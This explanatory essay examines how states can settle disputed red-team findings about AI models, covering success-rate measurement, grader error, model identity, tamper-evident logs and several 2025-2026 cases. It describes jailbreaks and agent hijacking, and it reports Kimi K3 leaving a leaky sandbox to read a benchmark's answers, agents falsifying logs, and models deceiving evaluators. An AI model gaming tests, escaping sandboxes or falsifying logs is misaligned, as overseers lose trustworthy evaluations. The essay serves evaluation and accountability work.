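# Settling disputed red-team findings about AI models between rival states

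## What a red-team finding claims and how a host can deny it

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model fail or misbehave, to learn whether and how it can. Developers do it to their own models before release, and independent researchers do it to models already on the market. Some governments now do it to models from rival countries. This creates disputes in which experts in one state announce that a foreign model did something dangerous and the developer's home state denies it. There is no settled procedure for resolving these disputes.

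Suppose experts in state A, the claimant, report that a model from state B gave usable help with a serious attack in 10 of 200 attempts. State B and the developer, who together are the host, reply jointly that this is false. A's finding specifies the model, the test conditions, what the model did, and how often. B's reply is less specific, because "false" could mean that A tested a different model, that A made up the transcripts, that the true rate is lower, or something else.

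### How such a test works

Red-teaming comes from computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team in that field as one that simulates an adversary's attacks to help defenders protect their systems. An attack on a language model is often just text. The tester asks for something harmful, perhaps in disguised form, or changes the settings under which the model runs. The aim is to get past the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from giving harmful help.

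A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether the output of each attempt counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes under a stated counting rule. In the invented case it is 5 per cent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate two uses of red-teaming that people in disputes tend to confuse. One is an existence proof, for which a single real example of the bad behaviour is enough. The other is measurement, where the argument depends on the number, so the counting rule and the grader matter a great deal.

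How A gets access to the model also matters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with the hardware can run the same copy. Other models run only on machines the developer controls, and everyone else uses them through a website or a programming interface. A downloaded copy includes the safeguards trained into the model, which whoever downloads it can undo, but not the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. A test of the weights and a test of the service can therefore give different rates for what both sides call the same model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it ran the weights locally instead of using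 the developer's service.

### Five claims in one finding

Whoever publishes "10 of 200" makes five separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

| What A claims | What A needs to show | What B usually replies |
|---|---|---|
| This was the model | Exact version, settings and route of access | Wrong model, or an altered copy |
| It produced this output | A complete record, safe from later editing | The transcript is a forgery |
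| It does so at this rate | All 200 attempts, the counting rule, the grader's errors | Nobody can reproduce it |
| The cause lies in the model, not in the test set-up | Comparison runs under ordinary conditions | The test was faulty |
| The behaviour is dangerous | Expert judgement of what the help adds | Harmless, or freely available |

A's experts can honestly misidentify the model they tested, because developers offer one model in many versions and modes and through several products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that a useful report must give the model, version, access channel and location, but most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. If the model is open-weight, B can also claim that A tampered with its copy before testing it.

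If the model sits behind B's service, B can easily deny that an output came from its model, and A will find the denial hard to rebut, because A sees only text and text is poor evidence of which model wrote it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their compressed copies, and the classifiers scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing identity tests on a service that honestly ran the model it advertised. Each test wrongly accused the service in at least one legitimate configuration, such as having the model's reasoning mode switched off. When they recalibrated the tests to tolerate such settings, one test did worse than chance at distinguishing the real model from a copy with its refusals removed.

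A host can also easily claim that a transcript was forged, since anyone can type one, and the claim is sometimes true. In *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about strange answers from its new search summaries, Google said there were a very large number of faked screenshots and named several topics on which the alleged answers had never appeared. It encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But it also admitted that some of the odd answers were real and that it had since made more than a dozen technical improvements, so a new search could not show what the system had displayed before those changes. To answer a forgery claim, A needs an attack record, meaning the logged inputs, outputs, settings, software environment and grades of the test, together with some reason to believe that A did not fabricate the log.

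A host may honestly say that a finding "cannot be reproduced", which sounds the most scientific of the denials. A model's output is usually partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. It is a separate statistical question how far a second test can fall short of 10 successes in 200 attempts before it contradicts the first. The two sides may also be counting different things. Suppose A's 200 attempts were 20 different requests, each tried ten times. If all ten successes came from one request, the attack worked on 5 per cent of requests; if they came from ten requests, it worked on half.

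Chouldechova and colleagues show how large this effect gets in published work. Many studies report the share of requests that succeeded, and count a request as a success if any one of many tries gets through. With a 1 per cent chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent. The figure of 392 comes from a real study, which gave its own method 392 tries per request and a competing method one, and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times at a high randomness setting and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study had sent the same requests once each and reported 31 per cent. The graders differed, which may explain a little of the 52-point gap,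 but hardly all of it.

The grader can also produce a finding when the model has done nothing harmful. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless outputs, a model that never helped will still be recorded as having, on average, 10 "successes" in 200 attempts. Graders also make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated graders kept mistaking a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A could therefore use a widely used grader in good faith and still misjudge B's model.

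A host can also accept that the model produced the output but say that the tester caused it, through odd settings, a leading prompt or persistence. OpenAI made this argument in 2024 against the New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement and offered near-verbatim articles from ChatGPT as evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024) reports that OpenAI told the court the newspaper had exploited a bug, tried tens of thousands of times and uploaded specific articles. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," OpenAI added. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports the newspaper's reply that the opening words or sentences of an article had been enough. The parties disagreed about what the test had been, and only a full record of it could settle that.

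The appeal to normal use is weaker when the dispute is about dangerous help, because someone planning a serious attack is not a normal user and may well be willing to try tens of thousands of times. B has a much stronger objection if A's own prompts contained the dangerous content and the model only rephrased it, or if A removed a safeguard that every real user would face.

Finally, a host can deny that the output is dangerous. At a closed meeting with US senators in September 2023, Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology's harms, said that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone can find that information on the internet. This account comes from a Washington Post report, carried by the Press Herald, that relies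 on two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, so the wording is uncertain. As reported, Zuckerberg did not dispute the output. He could have objected that Harris had altered the model, but his reply addressed only whether the output was dangerous. He may have been right, but checking would require comparing what the model wrote with what a search would have turned up.

Claimants do overstate danger. In the earlier study that produced the 31 per cent, the "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed that study's ten requests on political activities and found that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

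A host cannot use all these denials at once. If B says the test was faulty, it has more or less accepted that the transcript is real. If it says the information is freely available, it is no longer disputing that the model gave it. Getting B to say which of the five claims it rejects narrows the dispute before anyone reruns the test. Onlookers can also learn something if B refuses to choose.

### Replies that leave the facts alone

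Some answers dispute none of the five claims. The most awkward for A is "already fixed". B half admits the finding, but once it has changed a hosted model, A cannot run the old version again to confirm it. This answer fails for an open-weight model because the old copies are still in circulation, and Sinha and colleagues note that developers cannot mitigate flaws in such models after release. They also point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. A quick repair may block the requests that A reported but not similar ones.

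A host can call a finding politically motivated, and that is often fair. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the September 2025 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, quotes the US Commerce Secretary presenting the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A claimant does have reasons to exaggerate, which justifies checking the logs but doesn't show what they contain.

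"You do it too" is also usually true. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The participants planted malicious instructions in the material the agents process, and they succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models tested. "You do it too" would therefore be a fair reply if A had claimed only that B's model can fail. But A's claim is about how often it fails, and the models in the competition differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded.

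A host can also decline to comment, as Meta did on the Senate exchange. It may do so because it has no answer or because a detailed rebuttal would reveal how its safeguards work, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Why ordinary disclosure does not carry over

Computer security already has a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the product's vendor, sometimes through a coordinator, and the parties agree on what to share and when. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that disclosure needs care because knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if the people running the software cannot protect themselves. CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes the maxim "Presume Benevolence", because anyone who takes the trouble to report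 a flaw probably wants to reduce the risk.

Under that presumption, the vendor can rerun the attack in private and others can accept its verdict with little proof, because an unfixed flaw hurts the vendor and its customers. This does not work between A and B. A may gain more from embarrassing B than from a repair, or may want to keep the flaw for its own use. B may gain more from denying the flaw than from repairing it, and A has no reason to trust a test that B ran in private.

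A report detailed enough for B to repeat the attack also gives B a working attack, which may work on A's models. In the hijacking competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to succeed against weaker ones. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports on to competitors, even among companies in friendly countries.

The two states still share some interest, because if B's model really can help someone mount a serious attack, the target might be B. CERT/CC also allows that not everyone shares the same values, and recommends rewarding good behaviour over punishing bad. But no coordinator has authority over two rival states to give out such rewards. Cooperative red-teaming is very different from this dispute, in which B never asked for its model to be attacked. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues,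 2025) describes an exercise at a 2024 security conference for which model owners applied to have their models attacked.

### Who has to be convinced

The two governments are the obvious audience. A's must decide whether to restrict the model at home, and B's whether to press its own developer for changes. Both probably have their own experts and will believe them first. Third countries must decide whether to let ministries, banks or hospitals build on the model, but many could not repeat the test themselves. The people and firms already using the model have the most immediate stake. NIST warned of risks to application developers and consumers, and reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Users need to know whether the 5 per cent figure holds for the version and settings they run, which may not be the ones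 A tested.

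## Findings about Chinese and American models disputed in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, American and British testers from governments and private security firms have published findings against models from Chinese developers. The developers' responses ranged from no recorded answer to an offer of talks, and the two sides did not go through the five claims one by one in any of these cases.

### CAISI on DeepSeek

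On 30 September 2025, NIST announced CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test tasks). NIST reported that, with a common jailbreak (a request worded to make a model drop its refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Hijacking attempts were also, on average, 12 times likelier to succeed against agents running on R1-0528 than against agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

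The comparison used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which makes the gap harder to dismiss. But NIST's announcement says "twelve times" without giving the two rates, which could be 1 and 12 per cent or 8 and 96. For public jailbreak prompts, TechRepublic gives 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 opinion article in Just Security by a former State Department official, mentions a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. These figures may all be right, since they may refer to different models or different requests. But a host that wants to contest "the 94 per cent" first has to find out which requests it covers, and CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private.

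Outsiders can most easily check which models CAISI tested, because CAISI named exact versions and their weights are public. It is harder to check how dangerous the models are, because a model that "responded" to a malicious request has not necessarily given help that works, and the announcement doesn't distinguish the two.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose "adversary AI" remark accompanied the release, also said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the "adversary" label to the evaluators' report, but in NIST's announcement the label appears in Lutnick's quotation and in a description of CAISI's duties. A reader in a third country could easily conclude that the testers had treated the models as adversary AI from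 the start.

The timing of the results also invites suspicion. The Just Security author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months while its leadership hesitated. A host may fairly ask what other findings the department has held back and whether any were favourable.

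NIST's announcement contains no response from DeepSeek or Beijing. The two sides published conflicting figures in 2026, but these were about ability rather than safety. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. The two sets of figures could both be right, because the disagreement is about which tests should count. On a public science test that DeepSeek also reports, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a partly secret test of abstract reasoning, which DeepSeek had not reported, V4 scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63.

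CAISI took two precautions here that would also suit a red-team finding. It fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results, which answers the charge that it picked unflattering ones. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science test before relying on its own set-up. If a claimant can first reproduce the host's number, the host will struggle to argue that the claimant ran a broken copy. DeepSeek still can't rerun everything, because one of the benchmarks on which V4 did badly is a private software-engineering test that CAISI built.

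### Two assessments in July 2026

On 8 July 2026 CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. On 23 July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Just Security, this was UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, and its earlier published evaluations had covered only American systems.

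The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A model scores points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. It never reached the most severe stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

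The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole chain in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can but gives little indication of how often it would. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if given a way in and told to do so. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

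The main finding was that Kimi K3 is weaker than its American rivals. A finding like this is awkward for a host to dispute, because Moonshot would have to argue that its model is better at hacking than the testers thought.

The accusation is in a shorter passage, where the testers report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The test cannot support a contrast with American models because the testers, as they state, ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards (the filters and monitoring around the model) switched off. That is a sensible way to measure ability, since a refusal does not show whether a model could do the task, but it leaves unknown whether the publicly available versions of those models would have refused the same work.

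The testers reported that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests, but did not explain those specifics. They published four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when no outsider could run a copy. Afterwards outsiders could, at least in principle. Business Standard reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these need 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load the model, and few universities or governments have a machine like that to spare.

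A determined host could also use a small discrepancy in GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench. The Kimi K3 assessment gives the model 24 per cent, while CAISI had published 21.4 per cent, plus or minus 0.9, two weeks earlier. The gap may come from a different time limit or a change in the test software, but the later page does not explain it. That page is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" with no list of what changed.

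CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fuller document and the more useful example for settling a dispute. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers at the settings Z.ai recommends, and chose the compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. For the tests of safeguards, it ran the American closed models in the configuration the general public gets. It also warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ, especially on safeguards.

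The safeguard results were mixed:

| Test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak |
| Building exploits as an agent, 10 tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biological questions | Answered more of them than the American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking by publicly available attacks | Never fell for one |
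| Hijacking by attacks that a program kept refining | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones |

The first two rows are consistent because they cover different kinds of request. The malicious requests stated a harmful purpose, while the exploit tasks stated none and involved work that security researchers also do to get flaws fixed. Z.ai could argue that a model that helps with these tasks is doing its job. Both sides would then accept the transcript but disagree about how severe the finding is.

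Outsiders can check parts of this, because ExploitBench and the weights are public and CAISI describes its settings in some detail. But the 30 hacking requests and the biological questions are private, probably for good reason, and other models did the grading. CAISI notes that its biology test measures whether a model complies and in how much detail, "not accuracy". A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against a model as much as an equally detailed correct one. CAISI also says its figures are a lower bound on misuse, since it did not test copies with the refusals removed.

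CAISI's report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Either one of the dates is wrong or CAISI edited the report after 8 July, and readers can't tell which, or what else may have changed.

CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. This seems to be common among Chinese developers. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 model releases from nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results available at or before launch. It cautioned that the count measures what outsiders can verify and does not prove that the companies ran no tests. DeepSeek, for example, says it conducts safety evaluations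 and adversarial tests. Still, a developer that has published no figures can answer a claimant's figures only with a denial or with new figures produced after the accusation.

### The Kimi K3 sandbox

In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for testing software. Hardly anyone disputes what happened. Frontier was testing the model's skill at defensive security work, and the sandbox was meant to have no internet connection. The model examined its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It copied the benchmark's official files from there and read the answer, without attacking anyone.

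Sources disagree about what the incident shows about the model, and their headlines reflect this. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) attribute the incident to the model. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) attributes it to a gap in the sandbox, and *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Security Affairs) attributes it to both the model and its test environment.

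Frontier's statements support both sides of the dispute. In its report, as quoted by Security Affairs, Frontier calls the episode "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a task while missing its purpose, and attributes it to a network leak. It also advises other testers on how to check their sandboxes. Its staff were more critical of the model in the press. Business Standard reports that Paul Kassianik, a researcher at Frontier, told Wired that Kimi K3 pursues its goals "by any means necessary". Chief executive Yaron Singer told Bloomberg, as quoted by The Next Web (2026), that the public model lacks the guardrails of American models and that this makes it "a very good hacking model".

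Singer's comparison is weak. In the preceding weeks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments, and some had then broken into real companies. The Next Web reports Frontier's answer that those models were unreleased or had safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered, while anyone can download Kimi K3. That is a good reason to worry more about the consequences of Kimi K3's behaviour, but it is not evidence that Kimi K3 is more inclined to cheat than a released American model would be in the same leaky sandbox.

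The accounts also differ on how much internet access the model had, which matters for the cause. Business Standard describes a sandbox that blocked incoming traffic but allowed all outgoing traffic, so the model could look things up online freely. Security Affairs quotes Frontier as finding that most other websites were blocked. A model that finds the one open route out of a mostly blocked sandbox has acted more deliberately than one that uses an ordinary internet connection nobody told it to avoid.

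The accounts also differ on who ran the test. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, writes that the British institute operated the environment. Business Standard reports that Frontier ran its own test with software the institute developed, which fits Frontier's wording ("in our case"). Business Standard's version is more likely, which would mean that a single private firm, rather than a government with a reputation to protect, stands behind the result.

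This case would be the easiest for an outsider to settle, because the attack requires no secret prompts or dangerous knowledge. The outsider would rebuild the sandbox with the same hole, run Kimi K3 and several American models in it many times, and then repeat the runs with an explicit instruction to use no outside help. If most models take the shortcut, the test was at fault. If Kimi K3 takes it far more often, or ignores the instruction, Frontier's criticism of the model has some merit. Business Standard's account mentions no such comparison, number of runs, or reply from Moonshot about the sandbox.

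### Mindgard and Moonshot

In July 2026, Mindgard, a security company specialising in AI testing, found that it could jailbreak two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. According to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment that month.

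Mindgard more or less followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure, but it got an answer only after a journalist became involved. The timing was also unlucky, because Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July, Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights. Once the weights were published, Moonshot could not fix the copies people had downloaded.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter internally and was in discussion with Mindgard, but it didn't call the finding false. It also told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This is compatible with everything Mindgard claimed, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with a well-built jailbreak. Moonshot's results would contradict Mindgard's only if its tests had used comparable attacks, and neither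 bdnews24 nor Mint reports how Moonshot ran the tests or what the refusal rate was.

Mindgard's finding has gaps as well. The two accounts give no success rate, so they show only that the behavior is possible, not how often it occurs. Mint points out that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would work. A headline about "bioweapons advice" could therefore refer to anything from a workable method to confident but muddled text.

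Mindgard also claimed that hackers could use a compromised Kimi K2.6 to run code on the computing infrastructure behind the model and reach the internet from it. Nobody can check this by downloading the weights, because the claim concerns the machines around the model. Where those machines are Moonshot's, only Moonshot or someone it gives access to can confirm the claim. The talks between the two companies may therefore be more useful than a public rebuttal would have been, if the companies publish what they find.

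### An accusation without logs

The Chinese government itself responded publicly to a different kind of accusation, about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the practice. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

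Beijing answered the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. In the AP account, neither ministry mentioned CAISI's safety tests.

The Commerce Ministry's reply makes two denials that are hard to reconcile. It calls the accusation groundless, which implies that the companies did not do it, but it also defends distillation as a normal technique that everyone uses, which implies that they may have done it and that it doesn't matter. The agencies had made a narrower allegation, that the companies gained unauthorised access through multiple routes and shared bulk-bought subscriptions in breach of the American firms' terms of use. The ministry's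 general defence of distillation does not address that allegation.

China could easily dismiss the American distillation claims because the agencies had given it nothing specific to answer. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, complain that the advisory "provided no evidence". The AP, which had less of a stake, noted that the advisory contained more detail than earlier American accusations. Both descriptions can be true, because the advisory describes how companies allegedly carried out distillation but does not prove that a named company did so.

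More numbers do not necessarily settle a dispute. According to Business Standard, Anthropic alleged in a June letter to the US Senate Banking Committee that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models in six weeks. Alibaba denied it. The figures work out at about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might reach in legitimate use, so the allegation depends on the evidence linking the accounts to Alibaba and to one another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories were still rejecting the charge of distillation in late November.

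China's Commerce Ministry has made the same kind of claim about American AI companies. Chen and Li cite its July statement that many of them had used Chinese models for distillation. As they report it, the claim includes no company names or figures, the same defect they criticize in the American advisory. It is the closest thing to a Chinese finding about American models in this exchange, but it concerns how American companies build their models, not how those models behave under attack.

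Chinese commentators tend to read American security findings as a case for sanctions. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reproduces a Chinese journal's translation of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The translator's preface warns that the report does not represent objective fact and that its "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for the suppression of China. This is one journal's view, not an official position, but it has some basis. The Just Security article proposes more testing of Chinese models, jointly with allies so that Beijing will find the results harder to dismiss as protectionism. It also says the results should support trade restrictions, and urges the United States to "go on offense against China's AI developers". Joint testing would answer the objection that one government manipulated the results,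 but not the objection that the testers' governments have already decided how to use them.

### What an outsider could check

The table covers the four findings about how a model behaved. "Yes" means a well-equipped outsider could make the check, not that anyone has.

| Finding | Which model | What it produced | How often | Cause | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek | Yes, from the weights | Yes, where the prompts are public | Partly, as some benchmarks are private | Partly | Unclear from "responded" |
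| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Yes, once the weights were out | Yes, on ExploitBench | Yes, on ExploitBench | Partly, as the hosting limits are unexplained | Partly, in a network without defenders |
| Frontier on Kimi K3 | Yes, from the weights | Yes, by rebuilding the sandbox | No figure reported | Yes, by testing other models in it | No harm to others alleged |
| Mindgard on Kimi | Partly, as one claim concerns servers | Only with Mindgard's attack | No figure reported | Only with Mindgard's attack | Not established |

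The findings about Chinese models, on the left side of the table, are stronger than those about American models, largely because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights, which makes it hard for them to deny that an output came from their model. Publishing weights has made it unusually easy to accuse Chinese developers, but would also make it unusually easy to clear them.

American developers mostly keep their best models closed, so a Chinese laboratory that made a finding about one would start at a disadvantage. Even friendly governments cannot count on access. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing before release. They also mention American export controls that for a time restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The lack of comparable Chinese findings in these disputes does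 not show that American models would have passed the same tests.

Expert judgement of the danger is the weakest part of all these findings. CAISI's biology test does not measure accuracy, and Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work. This is understandable, because checking a weapon recipe properly is itself dangerous. But governments care about a finding because of the danger, which these testers left readers to assume.

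The two governments are closer on the principle than their statements suggest. China's own AI safety governance framework, published in September 2026, warns that models may get around protections, gain unauthorized access, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, according to Arab 48. So a Chinese official would find it hard to argue that a model could never behave as Frontier described.

Some accusations cannot be tested. In a joint report on Chinese AI models dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security properties of those models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may well be true of American models too. But if a good result can always mean that the evaluation missed something, Moonshot could not answer the committee even by passing every test in the table.

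## Proving which model was tested and that the record is genuine

A's transcript could be forged, or could come from another model or an altered copy of the one A claims to have tested. A therefore needs a record that outsiders can check against something A does not control, such as an independent timestamp, B's signature or the published weights.

### What the record has to hold

The record should contain everything an outsider needs to run the same test, and it should be hard for A to leave out anything unfavorable to its case.

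| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and route of access | B says that A tested something else |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text | A may have told the model to comply |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Nobody can rerun an output, only produce new ones |
| Every input and output, uncut | A may have hidden the prompt that supplied the dangerous content |
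| Tool calls and what the tools returned | Nobody can tell what an agent did from what its environment did |
| Software, numerical precision and hardware | A faulty set-up passes for the model's behaviour |
| Time of each attempt | Nobody knows which version the service was running |
| Grades, with the grader's version and instructions | Nobody can recount the successes |
| Failed attempts | 10 of 200 may really be 10 of 20,000 |

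Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pick each one partly at random. The software generates that randomness from a starting number called the seed, so a model rerun with the same seed picks almost the same tokens.

Claimants probably underrate the entry on software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking what a model server really ran, cites Moonshot's comparison of companies that serve its Kimi K2 model. Some of them were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version in how the model called tools. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing its likeliest tokens, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A finding made in those weeks could have described a fault in the service that the model itself did not have.

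On a hosted service, A can log only its own side. B may add a system prompt and filters that A never sees, and only B can log and supply that part of the record. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies record every input and output together with the seed, the exact model release and the code version. The log is meant to detect a hacked server sending out the model's weights hidden in ordinary answers, but it would also settle most disputes about how a service responded.

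VOA reports that agents under test have tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the logging system must run where the tested model cannot reach it.

### Committing to the record before the host replies

A should first publish a cryptographic hash of the record, which lets others detect any later edits without revealing the record itself. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the most common version. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. When A releases the record, anyone can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

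The date matters as much as the hash, and B has little reason to trust a date that A supplies. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, specifies how to get a date from an outside party. The claimant sends the hash to a Time Stamping Authority, which never sees the record itself and returns a signed statement that data with this hash existed at that time. The step costs almost nothing, and two different records are so unlikely to share a hash that both sides can ignore the possibility. Both sides do have to trust the authority's clock and signing key, but A can reduce the risk by using two authorities, one of them in a country that B trusts.

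If A does this before B replies, B can no longer suggest that A adjusted its log to fit the reply. For example, if B announces that its service was down on the day of the alleged test, A cannot then move the test to the day before.

The timestamp does not show that the model produced the text, because a forger can also hash a forgery and have it stamped. Nor does it show that the record is complete. A could run the test twenty times and stamp only the run with the most successes, or stamp twenty versions and later reveal whichever one suits it. To prevent this, A should also commit to a plan before it starts, with the 200 requests, the seeds, the grader and the counting rule, and announce publicly which hash belongs to the plan. A timestamped hash of CAISI's benchmark list for DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have let outsiders check that CAISI fixed the list before seeing any results.

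### Receipts from the host's own service

The simplest proof that B's service sent a text is B's signature on it. The service would attach to each answer a signed note containing hashes of the full input and output, the model version and the time. Anyone with B's public key could verify the note, and B could disown it only by claiming that someone had stolen its private key. Signing takes negligible computation, and the error rate is also negligible as long as the key stays secret.

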